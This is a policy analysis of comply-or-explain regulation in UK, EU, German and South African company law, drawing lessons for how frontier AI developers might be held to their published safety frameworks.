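# Comply-or-explain regulation as a model for frontier AI safety frameworks

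## What comply or explain is, and what it would be applied to

Comply or explain is a method of regulating firms through a published code that is not binding law. Each firm must either follow the code or publicly explain where and why it does not. British listed companies (those whose shares trade on a stock exchange) have reported on their boards this way since the 1990s, and Germany and the Netherlands, among others, use the same approach. Nobody seems to have published a full proposal to apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Those companies already write documents on how they will limit severe risks, and some laws require them to give reasons. Beyond that, the best evidence on how the method might work is its record in company law.

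The limit on how long a company's chair may serve is a simple example. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), a chair should not stay in post more than nine years after first joining the board. A company may extend that period for a limited time, but should then clearly explain why. This limit applied to Archie Norman, who has chaired the retailer Marks & Spencer since 2017. In October 2025 the company announced that he would stay for three more years from September 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *M&S Extends Chairman’s Tenure to Help Move on From Cyberattack* (2025) reported. It did not need a regulator's permission, but it did have to give reasons. FashionUnited's *Marks & Spencer extends chairman role* reported that the company had a long way to go with its growth plan and wanted stability at the top in the meantime. According to Marks & Spencer's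 *Marks and Spencer Chairmanship*, a committee of non-executive directors (board members with no management job) consulted shareholders, executives and advisers before deciding. The extension was subject to a shareholder vote.

Other companies have done the same. British American Tobacco announced in its *Board Update* (2026) that Luc Jobin would remain chair for up to two more years. He had been chair only since April 2021, but he joined the board in July 2017, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the code, counts a chair's tenure from the day they joined the board. Vox Markets quoted the company's senior independent director calling the extension a departure from the code. The law firm Macfarlanes, in its *Corporate Law Update* (2026), lists the nine-year provision among those that companies most often do not follow.

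### Where the method came from

Comply or explain goes back to the Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992). According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, the report's code is widely seen as the first comply-or-explain code. The FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the Committee in May 1991 under Adrian Cadbury. Two listed companies, the wallpaper group Coloroll and Polly Peck, had collapsed suddenly after publishing accounts that looked healthy, and Cambridge Judge Business School traces the Committee's creation to the resulting loss of investor confidence.

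The Committee wrote a short code of best practice on matters such as independent directors and audit committees. It recommended that listed companies state in their annual reports whether they complied, and that they "identify and give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". The Stock Exchange intended to make this statement a condition of listing, starting with financial years that ended after 30 June 1993.

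The Committee preferred this arrangement to a statutory code because it thought boards would be more likely to satisfy the letter of a statutory minimum standard than its spirit. A voluntary code could describe best practice instead, and shareholders could press slower companies to catch up. Smaller listed companies that could not comply with some parts of the code could give their reasons, although the Committee wanted them to work towards full compliance.

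The code was voluntary, but the Committee warned that legislation and external regulation would probably follow if companies did not back its recommendations. It added that any such regulation would be better directed if it enforced practices that had already proved workable, so the code could also serve as a test of rules that might later become law.

These were all predictions, because the code was the first of its kind and had no track record. The worry about letter and spirit applies to explanations too, since a board can write an empty explanation as easily as it can comply in form only. The Committee's confidence also rested on two conditions that anyone borrowing the method would have to check. First, its code closely followed what well-run companies already did. For example, around two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies already had audit committees. Second, the Committee expected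 shareholders, who held votes, to read the statements and act on them.

### The four parts

Comply or explain needs a code, a compliance statement, an explanation and an audience able to react.

The benchmark is the UK code, which has two layers. Its principles are high-level aims that every company must apply, for instance that no one person or small group should dominate the board's decisions. Its provisions are specific practices, such as the nine-year limit, and a company may depart from one if it explains why. A company can therefore depart from a provision and still apply the principle behind it.

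In the compliance statement, a company says either that it followed every provision throughout the year or which ones it did not follow. For example, Uniphar, an Irish healthcare company that has adopted the UK code, reports in its *Corporate Governance Statement* that it complies with every provision except Provision 19, because its chair has served more than nine years. The Financial Reporting Council's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) criticises companies that claim to comply "except as set out below" and then leave the reader to search the annual report for the exception.

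Comply or explain depends mostly on the quality of the explanations. The FRC wants a company that departs from a provision to set out the circumstances, give a convincing rationale for what it does instead, consider the risks of that alternative and how it will reduce them, and say whether and when it expects to comply. The explanation should be clear and persuasive. A company that keeps its chair past nine years, for example, should give its reasons and the criteria it used to decide. Boilerplate that would fit any company does not meet this standard. The FRC considers a good explanation evidence of better governance than box-ticking compliance, especially where a provision does not suit the company.

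In company law, comply-or-explain statements are meant for shareholders. The Cadbury Committee thought that compliance statements would give them a "ready-made agenda" for their dealings with boards, and it relied on this "market-based regulation" to put its proposals into effect. Shareholders can also vote directors out, since the UK code provides for every director to stand for re-election each year. The FRC reviews a sample of company reports for quality but leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

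Without the freedom to depart, the method would be a binding rule. A statute with a nine-year limit would have ended Norman's chairmanship in September 2026 whatever his board and shareholders thought of him. Companies feared a similar limit in 2018, when the FRC consulted on a draft of an earlier edition of the code that appeared to impose one. Board Agenda (2018) reported concern that it would affect many sitting chairs, 19 of them at companies in the FTSE 100 index of the largest listed companies. The FRC then added the wording that allows a limited extension with an explanation.

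Without the code, comply or explain would be plain disclosure. A company might publish its chair's length of service, but readers would have no way to tell whether twelve years needed justifying. Some of the UK code is itself plain disclosure. For example, companies should report how many times the board met and which directors attended, but the code sets no minimum number of meetings, so a company can report a low number without explaining it. The code does set a limit on a chair's tenure, and a company that exceeds it must give its readers a reason.

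### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present these are large models that can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers cannot fully predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they have to find out by testing. They worry most that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research, which could speed up the development of other abilities.

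A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. The fullest comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

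Most frontier AI safety frameworks work through conditional commitments. The developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could do so, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer promises stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to delay release and, under some frameworks, further development.

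OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, links a capability threshold to a condition on deployment. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

The Cadbury Committee could write down what good companies already did, so it matters how much the twelve frameworks have in common. Every framework in METR's comparison describes safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR warns that frameworks sharing an element can differ substantially in its content. Anyone drafting a code for frontier AI would therefore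 have a common outline to start from, but less settled practice on when a developer should stop.

### Two kinds of departure

An AI developer can depart from a code that others wrote or from its own framework. The company evidence directly covers only the first case.

The EU Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI may sign, is an outside code of this kind. Under one of its measures, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer that preferred another approach would be in Marks & Spencer's position, defending its departure from a practice recommended in a code it did not write. Its defence might resemble the statement in Microsoft's framework that the company uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing.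 If a code called for numerical thresholds, that description of method would become an explanation for not complying, and a reader could fairly object that any developer might have written it.

Departures from a developer's own framework are different because the benchmark is a promise the developer made. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model above some threshold until certain safeguards are in place, and then release one without them. The standard ground for departing from the UK code is that a provision does not suit the company's circumstances. The developer can hardly argue this, because it chose the commitment itself. California's SB 53 already obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

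However, a developer that promises little will have little to explain, and one that finds a commitment inconvenient can rewrite it, whereas Marks & Spencer could not change the nine-year limit to twelve. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, which is reasonable while knowledge of the risks keeps changing. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that METR quoted. A duty to explain breaches would therefore miss much of what matters unless it also covered amendments. Readers would also lose a common standard. They can hold every UK listed company to the same nine years, but two developers may set their thresholds in different places and describe them in different terms.

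### Between approval and publication

Comply or explain falls between strict and loose government oversight of these frameworks. Under strict oversight, a regulator would have to approve each framework before the developer could go ahead. Under loose oversight, a developer would only have to publish a framework, whatever it contained. Under comply or explain, a public code would describe what a good framework contains. The developer would decide whether to follow each provision and publish its reasons, so that people in a position to respond could judge the decision.

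Comply or explain would require less of the regulator than approval, because the regulator would not have to judge every framework in advance. A developer with a better safeguard than the one in the code could use it without waiting for an amendment. The drawback is that nobody outside the company is certain to stop a bad departure from the code before it happens. How serious this is depends on when the company discloses the departure. Marks & Spencer announced its decision eleven months before the nine years were up, which gave shareholders time to object, but a compliance statement in an annual report covers a year that has already ended. The delay does limited damage in the case of a chair's tenure, because shareholders can vote against the chair at the next meeting, whereas a developer cannot recall model weights it has released to the public.

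Comply or explain would make omissions easier to see than publication alone does. At present, a developer whose framework has no conditions for halting development can leave the subject out, and readers learn of the gap only by comparing the framework with others, as METR did. Under a code with a provision on halting, the developer would have to disclose the omission and explain it.

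## How UK and EU company law impose the duty

A voluntary code cannot oblige a company to report on its compliance, so the duty to report has to come from a separate binding rule. The London Stock Exchange first imposed this duty, and legislators and regulators now do. Their rules differ in what a company must disclose, who checks the disclosure and what happens if it is false. Anyone writing a similar duty for AI developers would have to decide the same three things.

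### The UK Listing Rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets in the UK, now sets the conditions for listing. Its *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024) requires a listed company to include two items about the UK code in its annual report. The first is a statement of how the company applied the principles, written so that shareholders can evaluate what it did. The second is the compliance statement, which must give the reasons for any departure and, where a provision imposes a continuing requirement, the period for which the company fell short.

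Marks & Spencer, for example, extended its chair's term. It meets its legal duty if its annual report names Provision 19 and gives the company's reasons, but it would break the FCA's rule if the report claimed full compliance.

Companies have less freedom with the principles, because the FCA's rule does not let them depart from one and explain why. However, the principles are so broad that nearly any company could claim to meet them. The first, for example, is that a successful company is led by an "effective and entrepreneurial board".

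The 2024 code added Principle C, under which a board that reports a departure should explain it clearly. Because this is a principle, a company cannot opt out of it as it can opt out of the nine-year limit. The FCA's rule requires reasons but sets no standard for them, so a company that gives a thin reason has probably still complied with the rule.

Some provisions also set their own terms for an explanation. Provision 5 offers companies three ways of hearing from their workforce, and a board that uses none of them should describe its alternative and say why it considers it effective. Under Provision 9, a chief executive should not become chair of the same company. A board that exceptionally proposes this should consult major shareholders before the appointment, give all shareholders its reasons at the time and publish them on its website, so shareholders don't have to wait for the annual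 report. Giving reasons at the time would also suit decisions that an AI developer cannot reverse, such as releasing a model's weights.

### Who enforces the UK rule

The FCA can fine or publicly censure a company that breaks a listing rule, and can penalise a director who was knowingly involved. The Financial Reporting Council reviews the reports of 100 randomly chosen companies each year, but it cannot order a company to follow a provision. Investors who relied on a misleading statement in an annual report may be able to sue the company if a senior manager knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was.

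Auditors must review only part of the compliance statement before publication, namely what it says about Provisions 6 and 24 to 29, which cover whistleblowing, the audit committee, and risk management and internal controls. They have no equivalent duty to review what it says about a chair's tenure. If a company publishes its governance statement separately from the directors' report, the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) requires the auditor to state whether the company has followed the FCA's disclosure rules on its governance code and practices.

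The FCA's rules also contain a non-waivable requirement that a company with a controlling shareholder be able to run its business independently of that shareholder. If the company stops meeting this requirement, it must notify the FCA and give the background and reasons in its annual report. Unlike under comply-or-explain, the explanation does not excuse the company, and the FCA may still act on the breach. If the board states that the company complies and an independent director declines to support the statement, the statement must record that fact. A similar rule for AI developers would let outsiders know when someone on the board disagreed with a claim about safety.

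The FCA also uses comply or explain for some of its own expectations. Listed companies must say whether women make up at least 40% of the board and, if not, explain why. The duty on climate reporting is more demanding. A company that omits disclosures recommended by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international expert group, must say which ones and why, what it is doing to be able to make them, and by when. In its guidance, the FCA says it would ordinarily expect companies to make these disclosures unless they face transitional difficulties with data or modelling. A regulator can therefore let companies explain and still say in advance which reasons it expects.

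### Provision 29 and the declaration on controls

A reader can check compliance with most provisions against a fact, such as the date the chair joined the board. Compliance with Provision 29 of the 2024 code is harder to check because it requires publishing a judgement.

The provision concerns a company's controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or detect errors, fraud and other failures. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first reports will appear in 2027. The board should monitor the company's risk management and internal control framework and review its effectiveness at least once a year. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, the board should then describe that work in the annual report and declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year. It should also describe any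 material controls that were not working on that date and what the company has done or proposes to do about them.

The 2018 code already provided for the review, and only the declaration is new. When the FRC examined 100 companies in 2023, 84 said they had reviewed effectiveness, but only 69 reported on the effectiveness itself. Just 27 covered all their material controls, according to the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*. Many boards therefore described the process but left out some or all of the result.

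Provision 29 is still subject to comply or explain, so a board may decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons. A board that does make it has wide discretion. It decides which controls are material, and the FRC understands that most companies have identified between 30 and 50. It need not list them or describe how it tested them. It also decides whether to get outside assurance, and the FRC prescribes no wording for the declaration. The FRC has not widened the external auditors' work. Auditors treat the reporting as "other information", which they read for inconsistencies with the accounts and with what they learned during the audit.

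The choice of date also matters, because the FRC does not expect a company to report a control failure that it fixed by the balance sheet date, unless the failure became public during the year. A board also does not have to revise its declaration if a problem comes to light later. If an AI developer made the same kind of declaration about its safeguards in December, the declaration could be accurate without mentioning a safeguard that failed in March and stayed broken until November.

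American law is stricter about verification. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the auditors of larger listed companies must give their own opinion on controls over financial reporting, and executives who knowingly certify a false report can face prison. Provision 29 also covers operational and compliance controls, but nobody outside the company has to test the board's declaration.

### The duty in EU law

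Directive 2006/46/EC introduced comply or explain at EU level. As a directive, it bound member states, which had to write its rules into their own law. The rules required listed companies to publish a corporate governance statement that identified their code and explained any departures from it. They also made board members collectively responsible for drawing up and publishing the statement.

That duty is now in Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013). The directive contains no code of its own. A company reports against the code its country subjects it to, or one it has chosen to apply, and must say which parts it departs from and why. A company that decides not to refer to any provisions of a code must explain that too. The UK kept this requirement in its disclosure rules after leaving the EU, and the FCA notes that a listed company automatically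 satisfies it by reporting against the UK code as the listing rules require.

Article 20 requires auditors to express an opinion on the company's description of its internal controls over financial reporting. For departures from the code, they need only check that the company has provided the required information, so they can confirm that it has given reasons without assessing those reasons.

The quality of those reasons became a concern soon after the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) noted shortcomings in companies' explanations and set out what a good one should contain. For each recommendation that it does not follow, a company should:

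- explain in what manner it has departed;
- describe its reasons;
- describe how the decision was taken within the company;
- say when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
- describe any measure it has taken instead, and how that measure achieves the aim of the recommendation or of the code, or contributes to good governance.

The list resembles the FRC's criteria but goes further on how the company reached its decision. A frontier AI developer that explained this would tell readers whether the board, the chief executive or a safety team approved the departure. Readers could learn a good deal from that even if the technical reasons were confidential.

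The Commission also recommended that codes distinguish clearly between parts that companies cannot depart from, parts subject to comply or explain, and parts that are purely voluntary. A code for frontier AI would probably need a similar division, because some safeguards may be too important for developers to depart from, even with an explanation.

A recommendation is not binding, however, and the Commission acknowledged that supervision was weak. Its 2011 consultation had found that few member states had a public or specialised body that checked whether companies' explanations were complete. Six years after the recommendation, ecoDa (2020), the European confederation of directors' associations, surveyed how countries monitored and enforced their codes and was still calling for improvement.

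### Explaining the absence of a policy

The EU used a looser version of the method for social and environmental matters. Directive 2014/95/EU added Article 19a to the 2013 directive. The article required large public-interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers, with more than 500 employees to describe their policies on the environment, employees, human rights and corruption, along with the results. A company with no policy on one of these subjects had to give "a clear and reasoned explanation for not doing so".

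Because this rule had no code behind it, a company had to explain itself only if it had no policy at all. One with a single vague paragraph on human rights owed no explanation. An AI developer with a vague safety framework would likewise owe none if the law required developers only to publish a framework or explain why they had none. Auditors had to check only that a company's statement existed, although member states could require independent verification of its contents.

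The EU has since replaced the rule. Directive (EU) 2022/2464 introduced detailed sustainability reports under mandatory European standards, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) then narrowed the requirement to companies with both a turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees. The changes took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states must write most of them into national law by 19 March 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Sustainability Omnibus Enters Into Force On 18 March 2026* (2026). The changes did not alter the duty to explain departures from a governance code.

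The new regime still allows explanations in a limited form. For its first three years of reporting, a company that cannot obtain all the information it needs about its suppliers and customers may explain what it tried, why it failed and what it plans to do. After that, it must use either information it obtains directly or estimates. Companies may also leave out trade secrets if they disclose their use of the exemption and reconsider it at every reporting date. Both provisions could work for AI developers, who often have good reasons for secrecy and may need time to develop a test, though an explanation accepted in the first year would not be accepted indefinitely.

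### Germany's declaration of conformity

Comply or explain has unusual legal force in Germany. Listed companies there typically have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that oversees it. Section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act requires both boards to declare every year that the company has complied, and is complying, with the recommendations of the German Corporate Governance Code. Otherwise they must say which recommendations it has not applied or is not applying, and why. The declaration must stay available on the company's website. When the section took effect in 2002, companies only had to list their departures from the code. The legislature added the duty to give reasons in 2009, when it implemented the 2006 directive.

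The German code divides its provisions much as the Commission recommended. Companies must disclose departures from its recommendations but not from its suggestions. Its principles mostly summarise existing law, which companies cannot opt out of by giving an explanation.

The boards declare that the company "is complying", so the declaration covers the present as well as the past year. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the consequences in February 2009 in a case against Deutsche Bank. Rolf Breuer, the bank's former chief executive, had made public remarks about the creditworthiness of the media entrepreneur Leo Kirch, and Kirch was in litigation with the bank over them. Breuer had since become chair of the bank's supervisory board. The bank had declared that it followed the code, which recommended that the supervisory board report conflicts of interest to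 the shareholders' meeting, but the board's report did not disclose Breuer's conflict.

The court held that a declaration must be corrected promptly once it becomes inaccurate. It also held that an incorrect declaration can invalidate the shareholders' annual vote of discharge, in which they approve the directors' conduct, if the error concerns a significant point and the directors knew or should have known of it. A shareholder with very few shares can bring such a case without waiting for a regulator to act, subject to conditions such as having attended the meeting and objected.

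Later rulings narrowed the remedy. In September 2009 the same court required the error to be serious enough to matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In 2008 a Munich appeal court had also allowed a challenge to the election of supervisory board members, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that an incorrect declaration does not invalidate an election. Losing a discharge vote is mainly an embarrassment, since discharge does not protect German directors from claims for damages. Directors may also owe the company compensation for a false declaration, but only if the company shows that the declaration caused it a loss.

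The German courts have therefore made it risky to claim compliance falsely, but not to depart from the code and give a weak reason, because these cases depend on whether the declaration is accurate. For AI developers, a rule of this kind would be most useful against a company that falsely says it follows its safety framework, and would do little about one that openly admits a departure and defends it badly. The duty to correct the declaration would also matter, since a developer's practice can change several times between annual reports.

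### Apply and explain

South Africa and the UK have both used a variant called apply and explain, in which a code has principles but no provisions that a company may depart from. The company is expected to apply every principle and describe how it does so.

King IV, the 2016 code from the Institute of Directors in Southern Africa, replaced its predecessor's "apply or explain" approach with "apply and explain". It cut the number of principles from 75 to 17, one of which concerns only institutional investors. The code recommends practices under each principle, but a company may choose others and explain how they achieve the principle's aim. The Johannesburg Stock Exchange requires listed companies to report on the code and makes some practices compulsory, including having different people as chair and chief executive. King V, published in October 2025, keeps "apply and explain".

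The Wates Principles are a similar code for large private companies in the UK, which are outside the listing rules. A group led by the businessman James Wates wrote the six principles in 2018, on subjects such as the company's purpose, the composition of its board and its management of risk. Regulations from the same year apply to companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with a turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion. These companies must state in their directors' report which governance code they applied, if any, how they applied it, and where and why they departed from it. A company that applied no code must explain why and describe its governance arrangements. The regulations are therefore a form of comply or explain, though companies can choose a code other than the Wates Principles.

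Apply and explain requires every company to describe what it does, so none can simply report full compliance. It also suits subjects on which good practice is unsettled, such as when an AI developer should halt development. Its weakness, which plain disclosure shares, is that companies don't have to identify where they depart from good practice. A company following the Wates Principles, for example, can describe its board favourably without drawing attention to how long the chair has served, or even mentioning it. The UK code uses apply and explain for its principles and comply or explain for its provisions.

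### The versions compared

| Version | What the company must state | Who checks | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Listing Rules | How it applied the principles; which provisions it did not follow, for what period and why | The FCA enforces the rule; the FRC reviews a sample; auditors review the parts on Provisions 6 and 24 to 29 | FCA fine or public censure; possible claims by investors who relied on the statement |
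| Provision 29 of the UK code | Whether material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and which were not; or why it makes no declaration | The board itself; auditors read the declaration for inconsistencies, and outside assurance is optional | As for the UK Listing Rules |
| Article 20 of the EU directive | Which parts of its code it departs from and why, or why it refers to no code | Auditors check that the information is there; national monitoring varies | Set by each member state |
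| EU non-financial reporting rule of 2014 (since replaced) | Its policies and their results, or why it has no policy | Auditors checked that the statement existed; member states could require verification | Set by each member state |
| Section 161, Germany | That it has followed and is following the recommendations, or which it does not follow and why | Auditors check that the declaration exists; shareholders can challenge its accuracy in court | Loss of the discharge vote if the error is significant; possible damages owed to the company |
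| King IV, South Africa | How it applies each principle | The Johannesburg Stock Exchange, for listed companies | Censure or fine by the exchange |
| UK regulations for large private companies (including users of the Wates Principles) | Which code it applied and how, with any departures and reasons; or why it applied none | Auditors, as part of their work on the directors' report | Criminal fine for directors who knowingly or recklessly approve a report that breaks the rules; possible compensation owed to the company |

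## How often companies depart from codes, and how well they explain it

According to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), 39 of the 100 companies in its latest sample departed from at least one provision of the UK code. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives figures of 28 for 2024 and 25 for 2025. These figures cover only the departures that companies disclosed, and they don't show whether the companies gave good reasons. Since 2020 companies have become much more open about departing from the code, but the reasons they give have improved less.

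### The yearly counts

Before 2024 the numbers were much higher. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC publishes reviews of reporting in 2021/22* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that 58 companies claimed full compliance in 2020, 36 in 2021 and 27 in 2022. The first two rows of the table show the number of companies that made no such claim.

| FRC review | Companies reporting a departure, out of 100 | The FRC's view of the explanations |
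|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | Mostly inadequate |
| 2021 | 64 | Not significantly better |
| 2022 | 73 | Too few were meaningful |
| 2023 | 63 | Some departures unexplained, some explanations boilerplate |
| 2024 | 28 | Called again for clear and meaningful explanations |
| 2025 | 25 | Increasingly clear and specific, though some were narrow |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent, and still in need of improvement |

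Macfarlanes reports that the FRC considers the 2026 figure broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern of around one third. The last three reviews fit that pattern, with an average of 31, but the seven reviews since 2020 average 48, which is closer to half.

Some of the movement is due to chance, because the FRC draws a new random sample each year. The drop from 28 to 25 is too small to show a real change. A rise from 25 to 39 would happen by chance only about one time in thirty, so companies probably reported more departures in 2026. The mix of companies may also matter, since the FRC found that smaller companies depart slightly more often than larger ones.

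New editions of the code also seem to increase departures. The 2020 review was the first to assess companies against the 2018 edition, and the 2026 review was the first to use the 2024 edition. Grant Thornton's separate *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) found that 59% of companies claimed full compliance with the 2018 edition, down from 73% with the previous edition a year earlier. But the 2024 edition cannot fully explain the 2026 departures, because the most common ones were from provisions already in the 2018 code.

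### Which provisions companies depart from

Companies departed most often from three provisions in 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). Under Provision 9, the chair should be independent on appointment and should not also be the chief executive. Provision 19 limits a chair's tenure to nine years. Provision 21 covers the yearly review of the board's performance, which an outside reviewer should carry out at least every three years.

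The FRC noted in 2025 that companies that keep a chair past nine years usually cite continuity, the chair's knowledge of the industry or the need for a smooth handover. Nine companies reported departing from Provision 24, on audit committee membership, in 2025. Most of these departures were temporary, and they often followed changes on the board.

The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) guidance of February 2021 separates short-term departures, which the company has ended or plans to end, from long-term ones with no such plan. The FRC expects more detail about a departure that will last indefinitely, but its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) found that explanations for continuing departures gave less insight than others, particularly under Provision 9. Where one person was both chair and chief executive, many companies wrote that responsibilities were sufficiently separate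 but gave little or no account of the checks on that person.

This pattern would be a concern in an AI safety code. A developer can easily explain missing a deadline because an outside tester was unavailable, but a decision never to use outside testers is much harder to explain, and readers would need that explanation more.

### Why a rising count is not in itself a failure

The FRC does not treat departures as a bad sign. Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said of the 2026 results that what matters is whether investors get a clear and convincing explanation. In March 2026 the FRC (2026) told investors that a well-reasoned departure is not a governance failure. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance* interpreted the fact that well over half of companies reported a departure in 2023 as a sign that many understood the code was not "comply or else".

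The FRC wrote the code and has an interest in defending its flexibility, but its own pension data give an independent reason to think that declared departures are a poor measure of actual ones. Provision 38, introduced in the 2018 edition, says that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. In the 2020 review, 11 companies declared a departure from it. The FRC calculated that these were only 16% of the companies with unaligned pensions, which implies a total of about 69. A year later, 27 companies declared a departure, and they were 43% of those with unaligned pensions, which implies a total of about 63. The number of companies actually departing therefore fell slightly while the number declaring it more than doubled. The declared figures alone would have suggested that practice was getting worse.

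The FRC noted that Provision 38 had historically drawn many explanations, but only three companies in its 2025 sample explained a departure from it. Companies had probably first hidden their departures, then admitted them, and finally complied.

The pension figures also show that a low number of reported departures proves little. The code may suit the firms it covers, or the firms may be departing from it without saying so. If every AI developer claimed full compliance in the first year of a comply-or-explain rule, the regulator would be right to ask which explanation applied.

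### Undeclared departures

Comply-or-explain fails entirely when a company claims full compliance while departing from a provision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) reported that an unexpectedly high number of companies in the 2020 sample claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports. One company did not acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit even though its chair had sat on the board for over 20 years. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Box-tickers beware*, companies that did not comply too often gave vague explanations year after year instead of declaring a departure.

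Some of these companies may have misread the code. Several provisions have many parts, and a company has to meet all of them to claim compliance. Provision 41 of the 2018 code, on the work of the committee that sets executive pay, had seven parts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) found companies that claimed to comply but left out one part, such as how they had discussed executive pay with the workforce. Others lacked the policy that Provision 36 asks for, which requires directors to keep shares after leaving, but said they would consider it when they next revised their pay policy. The FRC said that a company without the policy has departed from the provision, whatever it plans to do later.

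The same problem may continue under the 2024 edition, which asks companies to describe when they can withhold or reclaim a director's bonus. Macfarlanes reports that all but one of the companies in the 2026 sample had arrangements for this, but only 84% disclosed when they could use them. If the rest claimed full compliance, they made the same mistake. Provisions on AI safety would probably have many parts too. A measure on testing, for example, might cover who tests, when, with what access and how the developer reports the results. A developer that met three of these four requirements could call itself compliant in good faith.

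The 2021 review found undisclosed departures from at least ten provisions besides the one on pensions, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) said that such companies were misleading the reader. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC still warns about companies that report full compliance without disclosing a clear departure, and adds that this casts doubt on everything else in the annual report. Nearly all companies that declared a departure in 2026 named the provision, which is progress, but this doesn't account for companies that left their departures undisclosed.

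The FRC catches undeclared departures mostly by reading the rest of the annual report. It can do so because company law already requires companies to disclose many of the relevant facts, including directors' appointment dates and pay. Readers of an AI developer's safety report would rarely have such facts to check it against. If a developer wrongly claimed that its safeguards were in place before release, its other published documents might contain nothing to contradict the claim. Evidence of undeclared departures would have to come from staff, outside testers or an incident.

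### The FRC's five criteria

The Financial Reporting Council's 2026 guidance lists five things a good explanation should do, and applies them to a company whose chair was not independent when appointed:

- **Context.** The company names the provision, describes the circumstances and says why the chair was not independent at the start.
- **Rationale.** It sets out the arrangement it has chosen and why. Here that means the chair's skills and experience, and also why a new, independent chair might not offer the same or better.
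- **Risks and mitigation.** It considers what could go wrong, such as weaker challenge within the board, and says what it has done about it.
- **Timescale.** It says whether the departure is temporary or indefinite. If temporary, it estimates when it will comply; if indefinite, it says what might make it reconsider.
- **Clear and persuasive wording.** It uses plain language with enough detail for a reader to judge whether the benefits of the departure outweigh those of complying.

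The second criterion is the most demanding because a company has to argue against the alternative that the code recommends, not just for its own choice.

The FRC has become less strict about the list. In 2021 it let companies judge how far to address each criterion but expected them to address all five. The 2026 version calls the criteria "a helpful checklist" and drops that expectation. The 2021 guidance also said that a company with an indefinite departure must write a new explanation each year, and that shareholders' support, though worth mentioning, was no substitute for a full explanation. The 2026 version omits both points and puts more effort into persuading investors to be open to departures. Anyone copying the criteria for another field would do better to start from the 2021 text.

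### A weak explanation and some better ones

The FRC's guidance reproduces three weak explanations for departures from Provision 9. In one, a company reported that its non-executive directors "have determined that" the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

This explanation meets none of the criteria. It does not say why the chair was not independent on appointment, what the risks are or how long the arrangement will last. The reason it gives does not address the chair's independence, which is what the provision concerns, because a chair can be effective without being independent. A reader who worried that the chair was too close to management would learn only that the board was satisfied. The Financial Reporting Council commented that it is not enough to state that the directors have reached this view. Nothing in the explanation is specific to the company.

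The other two explanations are hardly better. One company said it had fully explained the matter when it appointed the chair, so the reader has to find an old document. Another said it wanted to keep the chair's skills and experience, which is a partial reason but applies to nearly every serving chair.

In 2021 the FRC offered a model explanation for departing from the pension provision. Before the provision existed, the company had signed a contract entitling its chief executive to a pension contribution of 25% of salary, while the workforce received 10%. It had since agreed with the chief executive to cut the contribution by five percentage points a year, had explained this to shareholders and expected to comply fully by 2023. The explanation gives a cause, a plan and a date, so readers could check in the next annual report whether the company had kept to the plan. The FRC's five criteria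 do not require that explanations can be checked later, but this quality may be the most useful one for AI developers, whose claims outsiders find hard to verify.

Both editions of the FRC's guidance use Rolls-Royce as an example. When Ruth Cairnie left the board, Irene Dorner took over as chair of the committee that sets executive pay, which put the company out of line with Provision 32. Rolls-Royce described the background, said how long the non-compliance would last and set out Dorner's experience on other committees. The explanation is good, but the case was easy to explain because the company had to replace a departing director and could say when the non-compliance would end.

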